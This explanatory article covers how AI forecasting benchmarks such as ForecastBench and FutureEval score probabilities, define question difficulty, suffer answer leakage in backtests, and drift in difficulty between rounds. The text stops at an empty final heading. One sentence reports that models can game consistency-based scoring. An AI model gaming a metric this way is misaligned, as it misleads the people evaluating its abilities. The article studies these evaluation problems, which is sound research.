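# Building AI forecasting benchmarks whose question difficulty stays stable over time

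## What does a forecasting benchmark measure, and what would stable difficulty mean?

A forecasting benchmark tests how well people or machines assign probabilities to future events. The organisers write questions, collect a probability for each one, and score the probabilities once the outcomes are known. Researchers run such tests on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and often give human forecasters the same questions for comparison. The interest is partly practical, because forecasts affect decisions and people who forecast well are slow and expensive. Karger, Chen and colleagues point out in *ForecastBench* (2024) that economic forecasts influence investment and hiring, and that forecasts of the Covid-19 pandemic prompted local lockdowns in early 2020.

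A forecasting question can't be reused once its outcome is public, so benchmark organisers have to keep writing new ones. This makes progress hard to measure, because if this year's models score better than last year's, they may be better forecasters, or they may have had easier questions.

### Questions, resolution and rounds

To score answers to a forecasting question, the organisers must set its resolution criteria in advance. One question in a 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus was whether OpenAI would file an initial registration statement for a stock market listing before March 15. The criteria for such a question specify what counts as a filing, which source the organisers will consult and what happens in odd cases. Metaculus includes the criteria in the prompt for its own bots, together with some background, the fine print and a summary of recent news. The organisers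 resolve a question by recording what happened. A question about the average US petrol price in April 2026, for instance, resolved at $4.103 a gallon, based on figures from the government's energy statistics office. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the 2026 tournament instead of resolving them.

A round is a batch of questions that forecasters answer at about the same date. The date matters as much as the wording, so the same question asked on two different dates is two test questions. An event may be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly settled a few hours before the question resolves. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) makes this point about its own benchmark, Prophet Arena, which excludes every forecast from the last three hours before resolution.

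### Two benchmarks

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, publishes 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites ("Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?"). The other 250 are dataset questions, which software generates by filling in templates from public statistics. In the September 28, 2025 round, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, one dataset question was whether the Philippines would see more riots over a coming 30-day window than its 30-day average for the past year. Of the two main leaderboards, Baseline tests models as released, without tools or market prices, while Tournament allows any tools or tuning and includes a recent market price in the prompt for each market question. A preliminary board gives early results on dataset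 questions, and the institute plans to retire Baseline, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*. The models are compared with 39 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who answered once, on July 21, 2024. In July 2026 the institute announced a new superforecaster round for the autumn and warned in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time.

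Metaculus runs the other benchmark, FutureEval. For its model leaderboard, Metaculus gives all the major models one simple prompt and has them forecast most of the site's open questions. It also holds a bot tournament every four months, in which outside developers enter their own forecasting systems for $50,000 in prizes. A team of Pros, whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site, also forecasts about 100 of the questions each season. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of those. The Pros had three days for each question and could talk to one another, while the bots had the last hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said. A little over half of the questions were yes/no. The rest asked for a number or a choice among several options, formats that ForecastBench does not use. FutureEval's human comparison is also much more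 recent than ForecastBench's. Wilson (2026) published the latest one on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. But each season has new questions, so differences in difficulty can still distort comparisons between seasons.

### Scoring a probability

ForecastBench bases its scoring on the Brier score, which dates from 1950. For a yes/no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A lower average over many questions is better, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets exactly 0.25.

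Metaculus bases its scoring on the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and zero is perfect. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. If an event doesn't happen, moving the forecast from 90% to 99% worsens the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98, and the worst possible score is 1. The same move worsens the log score from −2.3 to −4.6, and a forecast of 100% scores minus infinity. Partly for this reason, Metaculus rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's allowed range.

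To compare two forecasters, Metaculus uses a head-to-head score, which is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the Pros give it 70%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15 points.

Under both scores, honesty is the best policy. Let p be the true probability of the event and q the probability that the forecaster states. The event happens with probability p, and the Brier score is then (1 − q)². Otherwise it is q². The expected score is therefore

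p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which reaches its minimum of zero when q = p. A forecaster who does not know p minimizes the penalty they expect by stating their best estimate of it. For the log score, the expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, and since the curve bends downward everywhere, that point is the maximum. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when stating the true probability is the only way to get the best expected score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) sets out this definition for yes/no events.

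Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. One is the distance between forecast and outcome, without the squaring. If the true probability is 70%, a forecaster who honestly reports 70% expects a distance of 0.42, while one who exaggerates to 100% expects 0.30, which is a better score.

In March 2026, ForecastBench changed its headline number to the Brier Index, which is one minus the square root of the average Brier score, written as a percentage. Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50%, and perfect foresight gives 100%. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, introduced the index and described it as strictly proper, like the Brier score. A reader objected that on a single question the index depends only on the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed, adding that the mistake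 does not affect the ranking. The index is easier to read than the Brier score, but the argument that forecasters do best by reporting their true probabilities applies to the Brier score, not the index.

### What "difficulty" can mean

The other term in the formula, p(1 − p), is the expected Brier score of a perfect forecaster, one who knows the true probability of every event and states it, so that q = p. It is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, and 5/36, or about 0.14, for "will a fair die show a six?", an example in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026). No forecaster can get an expected score below this floor, so it is natural to call a question difficult when the floor is high. We will call this kind of difficulty outcome uncertainty.

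If half the questions in a round have a true probability of 0.5 and the other half 0.9, the perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.25 on the first half and 0.09 on the second, or 0.17 overall. If every question in the next round has a true probability of 0.9, the same forecaster expects 0.09, an improvement of 0.08 with no change in skill. Bastani and colleagues estimated in autumn 2025 that the best LLMs were gaining about 0.016 a year on ForecastBench, after an adjustment for difficulty. The example is extreme, but such a shift in the question mix would look like five years of progress at that rate. It could also reverse the ranking of forecasters scored in different rounds. Someone who answers 62% to every question in the second round, where the true probability is always 90%, is a bad forecaster, but their expected score is 0.168, slightly better than the perfect forecaster's 0.17 in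 the first round.

Another defect of the second round is that its questions are all alike, so anyone who notices that nine in ten come true can answer 90% every time and tie with the perfect forecaster. In the mixed round, answering 70% every time scores 0.21, against the perfect forecaster's 0.17. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns that a low Brier score alone does not establish how much a model has worked out about individual questions. The paper tests models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compares the models with a forecaster who knows only the base rate. Knowing the base rate can also improve scores in real rounds. In FutureEval's spring 2026 season, 67% of the yes/no questions resolved No, so a forecaster who knew nothing else about them and answered 33% to all of them would have scored about 0.22, a little better than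 the 0.25 for answering 50%.

With enough knowledge of the physics, even a coin toss might be predictable, and its "true probability" would then be 0 or 1. Outcome uncertainty therefore has to be defined relative to the information available when the forecasters answered. Each question resolves only once, Yes or No, so the data never include p, and benchmarks that use it need a stand-in. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* uses the market price as a rough gauge of how predictable an event is at each moment. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) averages the forecasts of all the systems under test and classifies a question as hard when the average is close to an even spread over the possible answers. Both measures depend on the accuracy of the forecasts behind them. If every system gives 95% to an outcome that is really a coin toss, the averaging method classifies the question as easy.

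Others use a simpler definition, in which a question is difficult if forecasters did badly on it. *Evolving with Open Worlds* also uses this definition when it compares systems that answered different questions, subtracting from each Brier score the average score of all systems on that question. This average is easy to compute, but it depends on the forecasters as much as on the question. If an event has a true probability of 0.95 and a group of weak models all forecast 50%, their average score is 0.25, as if the event were a coin toss, although a perfect forecaster would expect about 0.05. A stronger group would make the same question look easier. The average also depends on luck. If every forecaster gives the true probability of 90%, the average will be 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. This luck tends to cancel out over a few hundred questions, but on a single question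 the average may reflect the outcome more than the difficulty.

Item response theory (IRT), a method from the psychology of testing, defines difficulty in a way meant to depend less on who took the test. It uses all the test-takers' responses to estimate an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question, or item, on the same scale. An item's estimated difficulty therefore accounts for the ability of the test-takers who answered it. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies IRT to LLMs on ordinary right-or-wrong benchmarks, using a version in which each item also has a discrimination, meaning how fast the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A probability forecast is neither right nor wrong, so forecasting needs a modified model, but difficulty and ability can still be estimated together on one scale.

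These notions can differ completely for the same question. A coin toss has maximum outcome uncertainty and a poor average score, yet it is nearly useless for separating good forecasters from very good ones, because every competent forecaster says 50% and scores 0.25. A dataset question from ForecastBench asked whether Summer McIntosh would still hold the world record in the 400-metre individual medley a month later. Suppose the true probability was 98%. A perfect forecaster's expected score is then about 0.02, while a model that underestimates how long swimming records last might say 60%, for an expected score of 0.16. The outcome is almost certain, but the question still separates forecasters, at least at the lower end of ability. From here on, "difficulty" without qualification means a question's position on a scale shared with forecaster ability.

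### Reusing questions or replacing them

A forecasting benchmark that keeps the same questions can become easier over time, because newer models may have seen the answers in training. Early forecasting benchmarks for LLMs took roughly this approach, using fixed sets of questions that had resolved after the models' training data ended. Karger and colleagues give the example of whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated in 2023. That is a fair question for a model whose training data stop before the end of that year, but any later model may have read the answer.

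The organisers therefore write new questions without knowing how hard they are. An exam board could try out new items on a few hundred pupils beforehand. A forecasting benchmark can collect trial forecasts, but it cannot score them until the events have happened, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes can take months or longer. By then the answers are known, and the questions can no longer be used to test forecasting. Metaculus counts it as an advantage of FutureEval that its writers can make questions "almost arbitrarily more challenging" by choosing narrower topics and longer horizons. That helps against saturation, the point at which top scores leave no room to improve. But difficulty also changes whenever the writers change their habits, and nobody can tell by how much from reading the questions.

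The central dilemma is that a benchmark must either reuse questions whose answers are known or replace them with questions whose difficulty is unknown. One line of work tries to avoid this by scoring models on whether their forecasts are consistent with one another, which requires no outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* mentions this approach and adds that models can game it. Consistency scores also don't measure accuracy, since a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong about the world.

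Since no question can fairly be asked twice, stable difficulty must be a property of the scale and of question families, not of a single question.

A scale is stable if a given position on it represents the same ability in every round. An unchanged model with the same access to information should get the same position in the March and September rounds, within sampling error. The rounds need not be equally hard. In the worked example above, the raw score moved from 0.17 to 0.09, but a stable scale would have put the perfect forecaster in the same place both times and recorded the second round as easier.

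A question family is a set of questions made from one template or rule, such as the riot question with a new country or start date. Each member is a new question whose answer nobody knows yet, but the kind of task stays the same. The family is stable if its members' difficulty on the scale stays about the same, within some spread. We can then use past members to estimate roughly how hard the next ones will be. This partly resolves the dilemma, and it will suit dataset questions better than one-off market questions, which may have no similar questions to compare with.

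The two kinds of stability can fail separately. If the riot questions get easier because a conflict has settled into a routine, while other families stay equally difficult, a sound scale can register the change and allow for it. It is worse if every family gets easier by the same amount at the same time. The scores then look exactly as they would if every forecaster had improved, because they depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty. The organisers can't tell which happened from the new round alone. They need something that was present in both rounds and that they have grounds to believe did not change, such as an old model that they keep running under the same conditions.

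## How do answers leak into a forecasting test, and what do live questions prevent?

An old model can link two rounds only if it has no information about the outcomes in either, which is hard to guarantee when the questions have already resolved. Leakage happens whenever information about an outcome reaches a forecaster that should not have it. It is mainly a problem for backtests, in which researchers choose a past date, ask a model about events that were still undecided then, and try to keep all later information away from it. Researchers use backtests because they can score the forecasts at once instead of waiting for months.

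### How outcomes get into a backtest

Developers publish a cutoff for each model, the date its training data supposedly end, and a backtest treats anything later as unknown to the model. But a model may know about events after its stated cutoff. An August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that the same model gave the correct date, November 15, when its instructions said its cutoff was in November. Newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October, so the model may have guessed, and the paper treats the case as unconfirmed. The paper recommends a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, though the only strict limit is the model's release date.

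After this first stage, developers train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. The published cutoff may cover only the first stage, in which case the ratings can add a little knowledge from after that date. The paper gives no example or measurement of this, but it does describe a related case. The standing instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

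Most forecasting systems also search the web, and a backtest then depends on the search engine to return only pages from before the chosen date. A search for "jan 6", restricted to pages from before 2020, returned a misdated page with later information as the top result. Another prominent result explained how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with the date unless one knows about the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A search for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology. The Electoral College and virology pages may be correctly dated, but the search engine ranks them using present-day information, and no date filter can correct for that.

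Publishers also edit pages without changing the date. A search for pages from January to September 2024 about Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group, returned one dated January 14 that highlighted the group's 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Either someone had edited the page or the date was wrong. Financial records can also change later. In 2002, Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures.

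These are single examples, and for some time it was unclear how common such leaks were. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to collect about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, then had an LLM grade every page for information from after the cutoff date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major leak, and for 41% a page directly revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the shares were 81% and 55%. One question, from November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but that its owners kept updating through 2023, and a 2016 article whose sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023.

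The same researchers measured the effect of leaks on 93 questions for which a page revealed the answer. Their model had a Brier score of 0.242 when it saw only clean pages, barely better than answering 50% every time. It scored 0.108 when it saw only pages that contained a major leak or the answer itself. The average effect on a backtest would be smaller, because the researchers chose only questions with a known leak.

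The last way an answer can leak is through the question itself. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question to a model in 2025. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a Yes could not be known yet. If the model knows that it is 2025 and that the researcher already has the answer, it can work out that the answer is No. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Halawi and colleagues and at least 10% of those in a dataset by Tao and colleagues.

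Questions that software writes from old news articles have a different flaw. They can hint at their own answers, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which hardly anyone would think to ask beforehand. The paper measured this effect by training a small language model from 2021 on such questions and giving it no documents. The model chose the right one of four options up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. (The main text gives a similar figure for yes/no questions, but the appendix describing the experiment gives it for four-option ones.) On questions people wrote for Metaculus and Manifold, the same method got 55% and 59%, not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

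### The AIA Forecaster

The best-known dispute over a backtest concerns a system from Bridgewater, an investment firm. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench questions that had already resolved. On the original 498 questions from July 2024, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076, against 0.1110 for the median superforecaster forecast. On an updated snapshot with 602 questions, the scores were 0.1099 and 0.1152. Neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.15 and 0.09).

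The system makes ten separate forecasts for each question, each with its own web searches. A supervising model then looks into the disagreements, and a fixed formula moves the answer away from 50%, because LLMs tend to hedge. Before this adjustment, the system scored 0.1125 on the first set, slightly worse than the superforecasters. The paper reports that the adjusted system still scores better than the superforecasters even when their answers are adjusted the same way.

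The Bridgewater team knew that its searches could leak. When it asked a search service for the share price of the fashion company Tapestry and set a cutoff of July 21, 2024, the service returned a price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page. The team therefore had an LLM flag suspicious search results and checked 502 results by hand. It found 25 real leaks, of which the LLM had caught 16, and estimated that 1.65% of all search results leaked. The team then measured the effect on a version of the system without the supervisor and the final formula. Removing every flagged result changed the score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. A harsher check, which replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flags, gave 0.1166.

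A change of 0.0007 is small compared with the 0.0034 gap between the system and the superforecasters on the first set, so the leaks that the LLM could recognise do not explain the result. But the LLM missed more than a third of the leaks in the hand-checked sample, and neither check removes those. The 1.65% rate is also per search result, and each forecast uses many results. If a question used 20 results and leaks were spread randomly across results, the chance of at least one leak would be about 28%.

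The checks also cover only leaks through search. To rule out leaks from the model's memory, the team relied on the published cutoff of OpenAI's o3, which the paper gives as May 2024 in one place and October 2023 in another. Both dates are earlier than the questions, but OpenAI's documentation for o3 dates from April 2025, months after the first questions had resolved, so by the release-date standard the model could have learned some answers in training.

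The same paper contains a clear case of leakage that looked like skill. On a harder set of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076 (lower is better), well ahead of the next-best model, at 0.1195, and ahead of the market itself, at 0.1106. The team dismissed the score as illusory after finding that 17% of the model's news queries had returned leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions.

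Metaculus does not accept backtests as proof that AI has caught up with superforecasters, because the backtests so far have not ruled out leakage or statistical noise, though it considers Bridgewater's the most careful attempt. The objection seems right about parity. Bridgewater also ran a live test in August 2025, and its system scored 0.1002 on 64 prediction-market questions, compared with 0.1111 for the market. That is encouraging, but 64 questions are too few to tell the two apart, and no superforecasters took part. The Forecasting Research Institute said in July 2026 that models have likely reached parity, referring to ForecastBench's live rounds.

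### What the defences cost

Live questions prevent all the leaks described so far, because their outcomes don't exist yet. The drawback is that developers have to wait for scores. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, gives the example of a FutureEval question about the level of norovirus in US wastewater on August 1, 2026. Its bot had submitted a forecast, but the forecast couldn't be scored until after that date. A developer who changes a prompt in the meantime can't rerun the old prompt on last quarter's questions to see whether the change helped.

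FutureSearch's alternative is Bench to the Future, a series of backtests in which agents search a stored copy of the web. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz et al., 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions and 15 million documents. Every agent gets the same questions and evidence, so the benchmark can detect differences of 0.004 in the Brier score, about a quarter of the yearly improvement of the best LLMs on ForecastBench (0.016). *FutureSim* (2026) uses a similar method with 7.36 million news articles. About 7.12 million are available from the start, and the other 244,000 arrive over 88 simulated days. Agents have no other access to the web.

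A stored collection of pages prevents later edits, but it does not fix the ranking problem if a current search engine chooses which pages to show. According to El Lahib and colleagues, the first Bench to the Future used live Google search for this. A stored collection also can't stop a model from remembering the answers, so the questions expire as newer models come out. Wildman (2025), in *Bench to the Future*, promised to keep adding questions as training cutoffs advance. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, automate the whole process with software that finds events and writes and resolves questions for any past date. But the difficulty of new questions is unknown, as it is in a live benchmark. Versions with the same name can also differ in size. FutureSearch's leaderboard for the third edition of Bench to the Future has 2,386 questions,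 while Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page describes 1,907, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.

Other researchers keep the live web and filter it more strictly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines four layers: the search engine's date filter, an LLM that looks for leaks in the results, date limits on other data tools, and a block on the sites that will resolve the question. Filters of this kind still miss some leaks. An audit in *OracleProto* (2026) found leaks in 137 of 10,000 search results that had passed the filter. Strict filters can also inflate a model's score, because they remove whole pages that were edited after the forecast date, along with any misleading evidence that a forecaster at the time would have had to weigh.

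Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, check the model's reasoning instead of the pages. They split its explanation into single claims, estimate how much each claim moved the forecast, and look up when each became public. From this they calculate the share of the reasoning behind a forecast that rests on later information. They tested three models on 827 questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs. The share was at most 0.6% without search and 17% to 18.5% with date-filtered search. It fell to between 2.7% and 4.2% when a second program rejected claims that rested on later information and had the model try again. On an older set of questions, accuracy was 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points lower with this program than with unchecked search, presumably in part because the leaks had been raising accuracy.

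A more radical defence is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. This prevents leakage by construction, but Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, point out that the cutoff must then be earlier than every question in the test. The resulting model will be too outdated to stand in for the one researchers want to test. Researchers can instead take an existing model and use only questions that resolved after its release. That window is shrinking as developers release models faster, which leaves fewer questions and shorter forecasting horizons.

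### What live questions leave open

A live benchmark prevents answers from leaking only if forecasts are made by the deadline. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) compares several agents on 229 resolved ForecastBench questions. The comparison agents made their forecasts after the deadline, when a web search could return the outcomes, a risk the paper acknowledges. Such scores are backtest results, even though the questions come from a live benchmark.

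An outcome can also be nearly settled before forecasts are due. ForecastBench's riot questions cover the 30 days before the resolution date. If such a question resolves a week after the due date, 23 of the 30 days have passed by the time forecasts are submitted. Using the published count of riots for those days is legitimate, but the score then partly measures whether a forecaster looked it up.

A model can also find and copy a crowd forecast instead of making its own, because many benchmark questions come from sites where people have been forecasting the same event for months. *ForecastGym* (2026) withholds 6.5% of all search results to hide market prices from the model.

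Teams can also gain by entering more than once. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives a toy example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether a whole series of further tosses favours heads or tails by two to one. An honest forecaster answers 50% each time and gets an average log score of −0.69. A forecaster who always gives heads a two-thirds chance averages −0.64 if the series favours heads and −0.87 if it favours tails, or about −0.75 overall, which is worse than the honest score. But a team with two entries can bet on heads with one and tails with the other, and over a long series one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster. Real questions can also depend on a shared event, such as an election that affects dozens of policies. The top score in a large field therefore overstates the skill behind it, and the overstatement grows with the number of entries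 each team may submit.

Finally, new questions can reuse old templates. In the paper's breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, 3,220 came from one database of political violence, and each followed one of two templates. A team can look up how often each template resolved Yes in past rounds and train on the results. Its scores on these templates then improve without any outcome leaking and without any gain in forecasting elsewhere.

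Bridgewater's tests give an idea of how much a small adjustment can change a score. When Alur and colleagues fitted the formula that corrects for hedging to the ForecastBench questions themselves, each time leaving out the question to be scored, their system scored 0.1071. When they fitted it to a different dataset, the system scored 0.1104. The difference is about as large as the system's lead over the superforecasters. For the published result, they used a fixed value from earlier research to avoid this kind of overfitting.

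### When leakage looks like falling difficulty

Suppose a benchmark keeps the same questions for three years and tests each new model on them. Each new model's training data include more of the outcomes, so scores rise every year and the questions seem to get easier, even if no model forecasts better than the first.

Zhang and Stadie work out what such a benchmark would look like. Let h be the forecast that a model would make honestly and y the outcome, 0 or 1. They assume that leaked knowledge pulls the forecast part of the way towards the outcome, to (1 − w)h + wy, where w is between 0 (no leak) and 1 (the model knows the answer). The remaining error is (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier score falls from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)². The improvement is

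(h − y)² × w(2 − w).

With w = 0.5, the improvement is 75% of what the model would gain from knowing the answer. For example, if an event happens after an honest forecast of 20%, the honest score is 0.64. The leak moves the forecast to 60% and the score to 0.16. The improvement is proportional to the honest score, so scores improve most on questions the model would have got badly wrong and hardly change on easy ones.

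To test this, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks in training data. They trained two copies of an open model on the same 95 million tokens (pieces of text), including news-style documents about 988 ForecastBench questions, except that only the first copy's documents stated the outcomes. The two copies did equally well on questions with no planted documents. With 64 documents per question, the first copy's Brier score was better by 0.063. This advantage ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth, where the formula had predicted a larger one. Across all questions with planted documents, the advantage averaged 0.024, or about a year and a half of progress at ForecastBench's estimated rate.

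The usual check for leakage, whether a model does better on questions from before its cutoff than on later ones, is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so no outcome could be in the training data. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061. A model's knowledge becomes stale after its cutoff, so its scores can fall on later questions even without leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores and outcomes alone can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions there are.

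Some outside information is therefore necessary, and the paper proposes two kinds. One is the cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in the score at that date points to a leak. The other is a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes but whose knowledge fades in a similar way. Subtracting the change in its score over time from the change in the first model's score leaves the part due to the leak. A third method, rewording the same question many times and comparing the answers, can at best detect a leak without measuring it, and it failed a preliminary check on real models.

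With these tools, the researchers found one clear signal, a jump of 0.078 in GPT-5.5's score at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), relative to forecasts that two older OpenAI models had made live. The jump probably overstates the gain on a typical question. In the experiment with planted leaks, the same method estimated an average gain of 0.052 when the true average was 0.024, partly because the planted documents also made the model worse on later questions.

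These tests found no significant leak in the other models, but they could have missed leaks smaller than about 0.05, or in some cases 0.11. A leak of 0.05 equals about three years of progress at 0.016 a year, so a benchmark could pass such a test even if its entire trend came from leakage.

Leakage can also make questions seem to get harder over time. El Lahib and colleagues found later information in 46% of the pages that Google returned for questions from 2021, but in only 27% for questions from 2025, because the older pages had had more time to change. A model tested today on questions from all these years would get the most help from leaks on the oldest questions, so the recent ones would look harder.

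The safest data for measuring drift are forecasts timestamped before the outcome, such as those in ForecastBench's archive. The same applies to forecasts from an old model used to link rounds. If the model misses a round and the organisers later run it on those questions with web search, they are comparing a live score with a backtest.

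## Why does difficulty change between rounds, and how can the supply of questions limit it?

Even when no answers leak, an unchanged forecaster can score better in one round than in the next because the questions are easier. Events in the world can change the difficulty, as when a financial panic makes prices harder to predict. The selection of questions can also change it, in many ways that organisers can control before they publish a round.

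### Time left before resolution

Distant events are usually harder to forecast than near ones, but it is difficult to measure how much harder from ordinary questions, because people ask different things about the next month than about the next decade. If the long-range questions are mostly about dramatic events that rarely happen, a forecaster can score well on them by answering 3% every time. A fair comparison keeps the event the same and varies only the time left before it, as *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) does by having models forecast the same football matches at different horizons.

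*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) measured the effect of the horizon in the computer strategy game Freeciv. Models read a report on the state of a game at turn 60, then answered matching questions about seven later dates, from turn 90 to turn 270. Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes/no questions was 0.205 at the shortest horizon and 0.264 at the longest. The difference of 0.059 is more than three years of progress at ForecastBench's estimated rate of 0.016 a year.

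However, the scores were worst at the fifth horizon, at 0.287, and then improved a little. On questions that asked for a number, such as how many cities a civilisation would have, the average error grew at every step and was almost five times as large at the end as at the start. This difference may exist because a trend can settle a yes/no question. A growing civilisation may be about as likely as not to have more than 25 cities at turn 210 and nearly certain to have that many by turn 270, even though the exact number is harder to guess.

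The horizon also affects comparisons between new and old rounds. Each dataset question in ForecastBench has up to eight forecast dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. Two weeks after the due date, only the 7-day forecasts have scores, so a new round's average covers an easier task than the average for a round from last year. For questions with deadlines, early results include too many Yeses, because a question like "Will the two leaders meet by December?" can resolve Yes as soon as they meet but can't resolve No until December.

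### The share of questions that resolve Yes

In the second quarter of 2025, 20% of the yes/no questions in Metaculus's bot tournament resolved Yes, compared with 33% in spring 2026. A forecaster who answers every question with this share, b, has a Brier score of b(1 − b), which worsened from 0.16 to 0.22.

A standard formula shows how this affects other forecasters:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + b(1 − b).

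Calibration error measures the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate questions that resolve Yes from those that resolve No. The last term is the same for every forecaster. It differs from outcome uncertainty, because half the questions in a round might resolve Yes even though every answer is obvious in advance. In that case, a good forecaster's refinement would cancel the last term completely, so a shift in the share of Yes outcomes affects weak forecasters most.

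### Topics and formats

Scores also differ by topic. On the Polymarket questions in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Claude Opus 4.1 had a better Brier score on geopolitics (0.102) than on sport (0.205). The overall scores of the four Claude models in the study ranged only from 0.183 to 0.192, so changing the topics could affect scores more than changing the model. Adding geopolitics questions would not help every model, since Claude Opus 4.6 did worst on geopolitics, at 0.229. Only 34 questions were about geopolitics, so part of this contrast may be luck. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) also found that accuracy varied sharply by subject, and that giving models news articles helped in some subjects and hurt in others.

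Adding question formats can change a benchmark's difficulty, as Metaculus's tournaments show. They had only yes/no questions in 2024, and in the last quarter of that year the bot team scored 8.9 points per question below the Pros. In early 2025 Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions, and the gap grew to 17.7 points. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* (Wilson and Bash, 2025) also gives the gap for each format. It had hardly changed on yes/no questions, at 9.8 points, and was 8.7 on numeric questions and 37.5 on multiple-choice ones. The comparison is a little rough, since there were only 24 multiple-choice questions and some of the 2024 yes/no questions were numeric or multiple-choice questions that the writers had recast.

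### Markets that are already close to certain

Dominus found in August 2026 that half of ForecastBench's market questions were priced within 0.05 of 0 or 1. If such a price is correct, a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of at most 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a question priced at 50%. The average score therefore depends heavily on the proportion of near-certain questions, which can change as questions resolve. Between April and August 2026, the market's own average Brier score on the resolved questions rose 37% to 0.077, which also moved the benchmark's published index.

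Comparing forecasters with the market does not remove the problem, because the result can still depend on when they forecast and how uncertain the market is. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) had ten models forecast 150 markets on the exchange Kalshi at five points in each market's life, without showing them the price. It measured skill as one minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so a positive number means the model beat the market. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 scored +0.17 just after markets opened and −0.83 just before they closed. It scored +0.30 when the price was within 10 percentage points of 50%, and −0.69 when it was within 10 points of 0% or 100%.

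Part of this pattern comes from dividing by a small number. If the market scores 0.03 and the model 0.05, the model's skill is −0.67, although the gap is only 0.02. But Dominus subtracted the market's score instead of dividing by it and still found a pattern in the same direction. The average forecaster did better relative to the market where the price was least certain, with a spread of 0.035 between the extremes. A round with more undecided markets would therefore raise the average forecaster's relative score under subtraction too.

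### Volatile periods and new question writers

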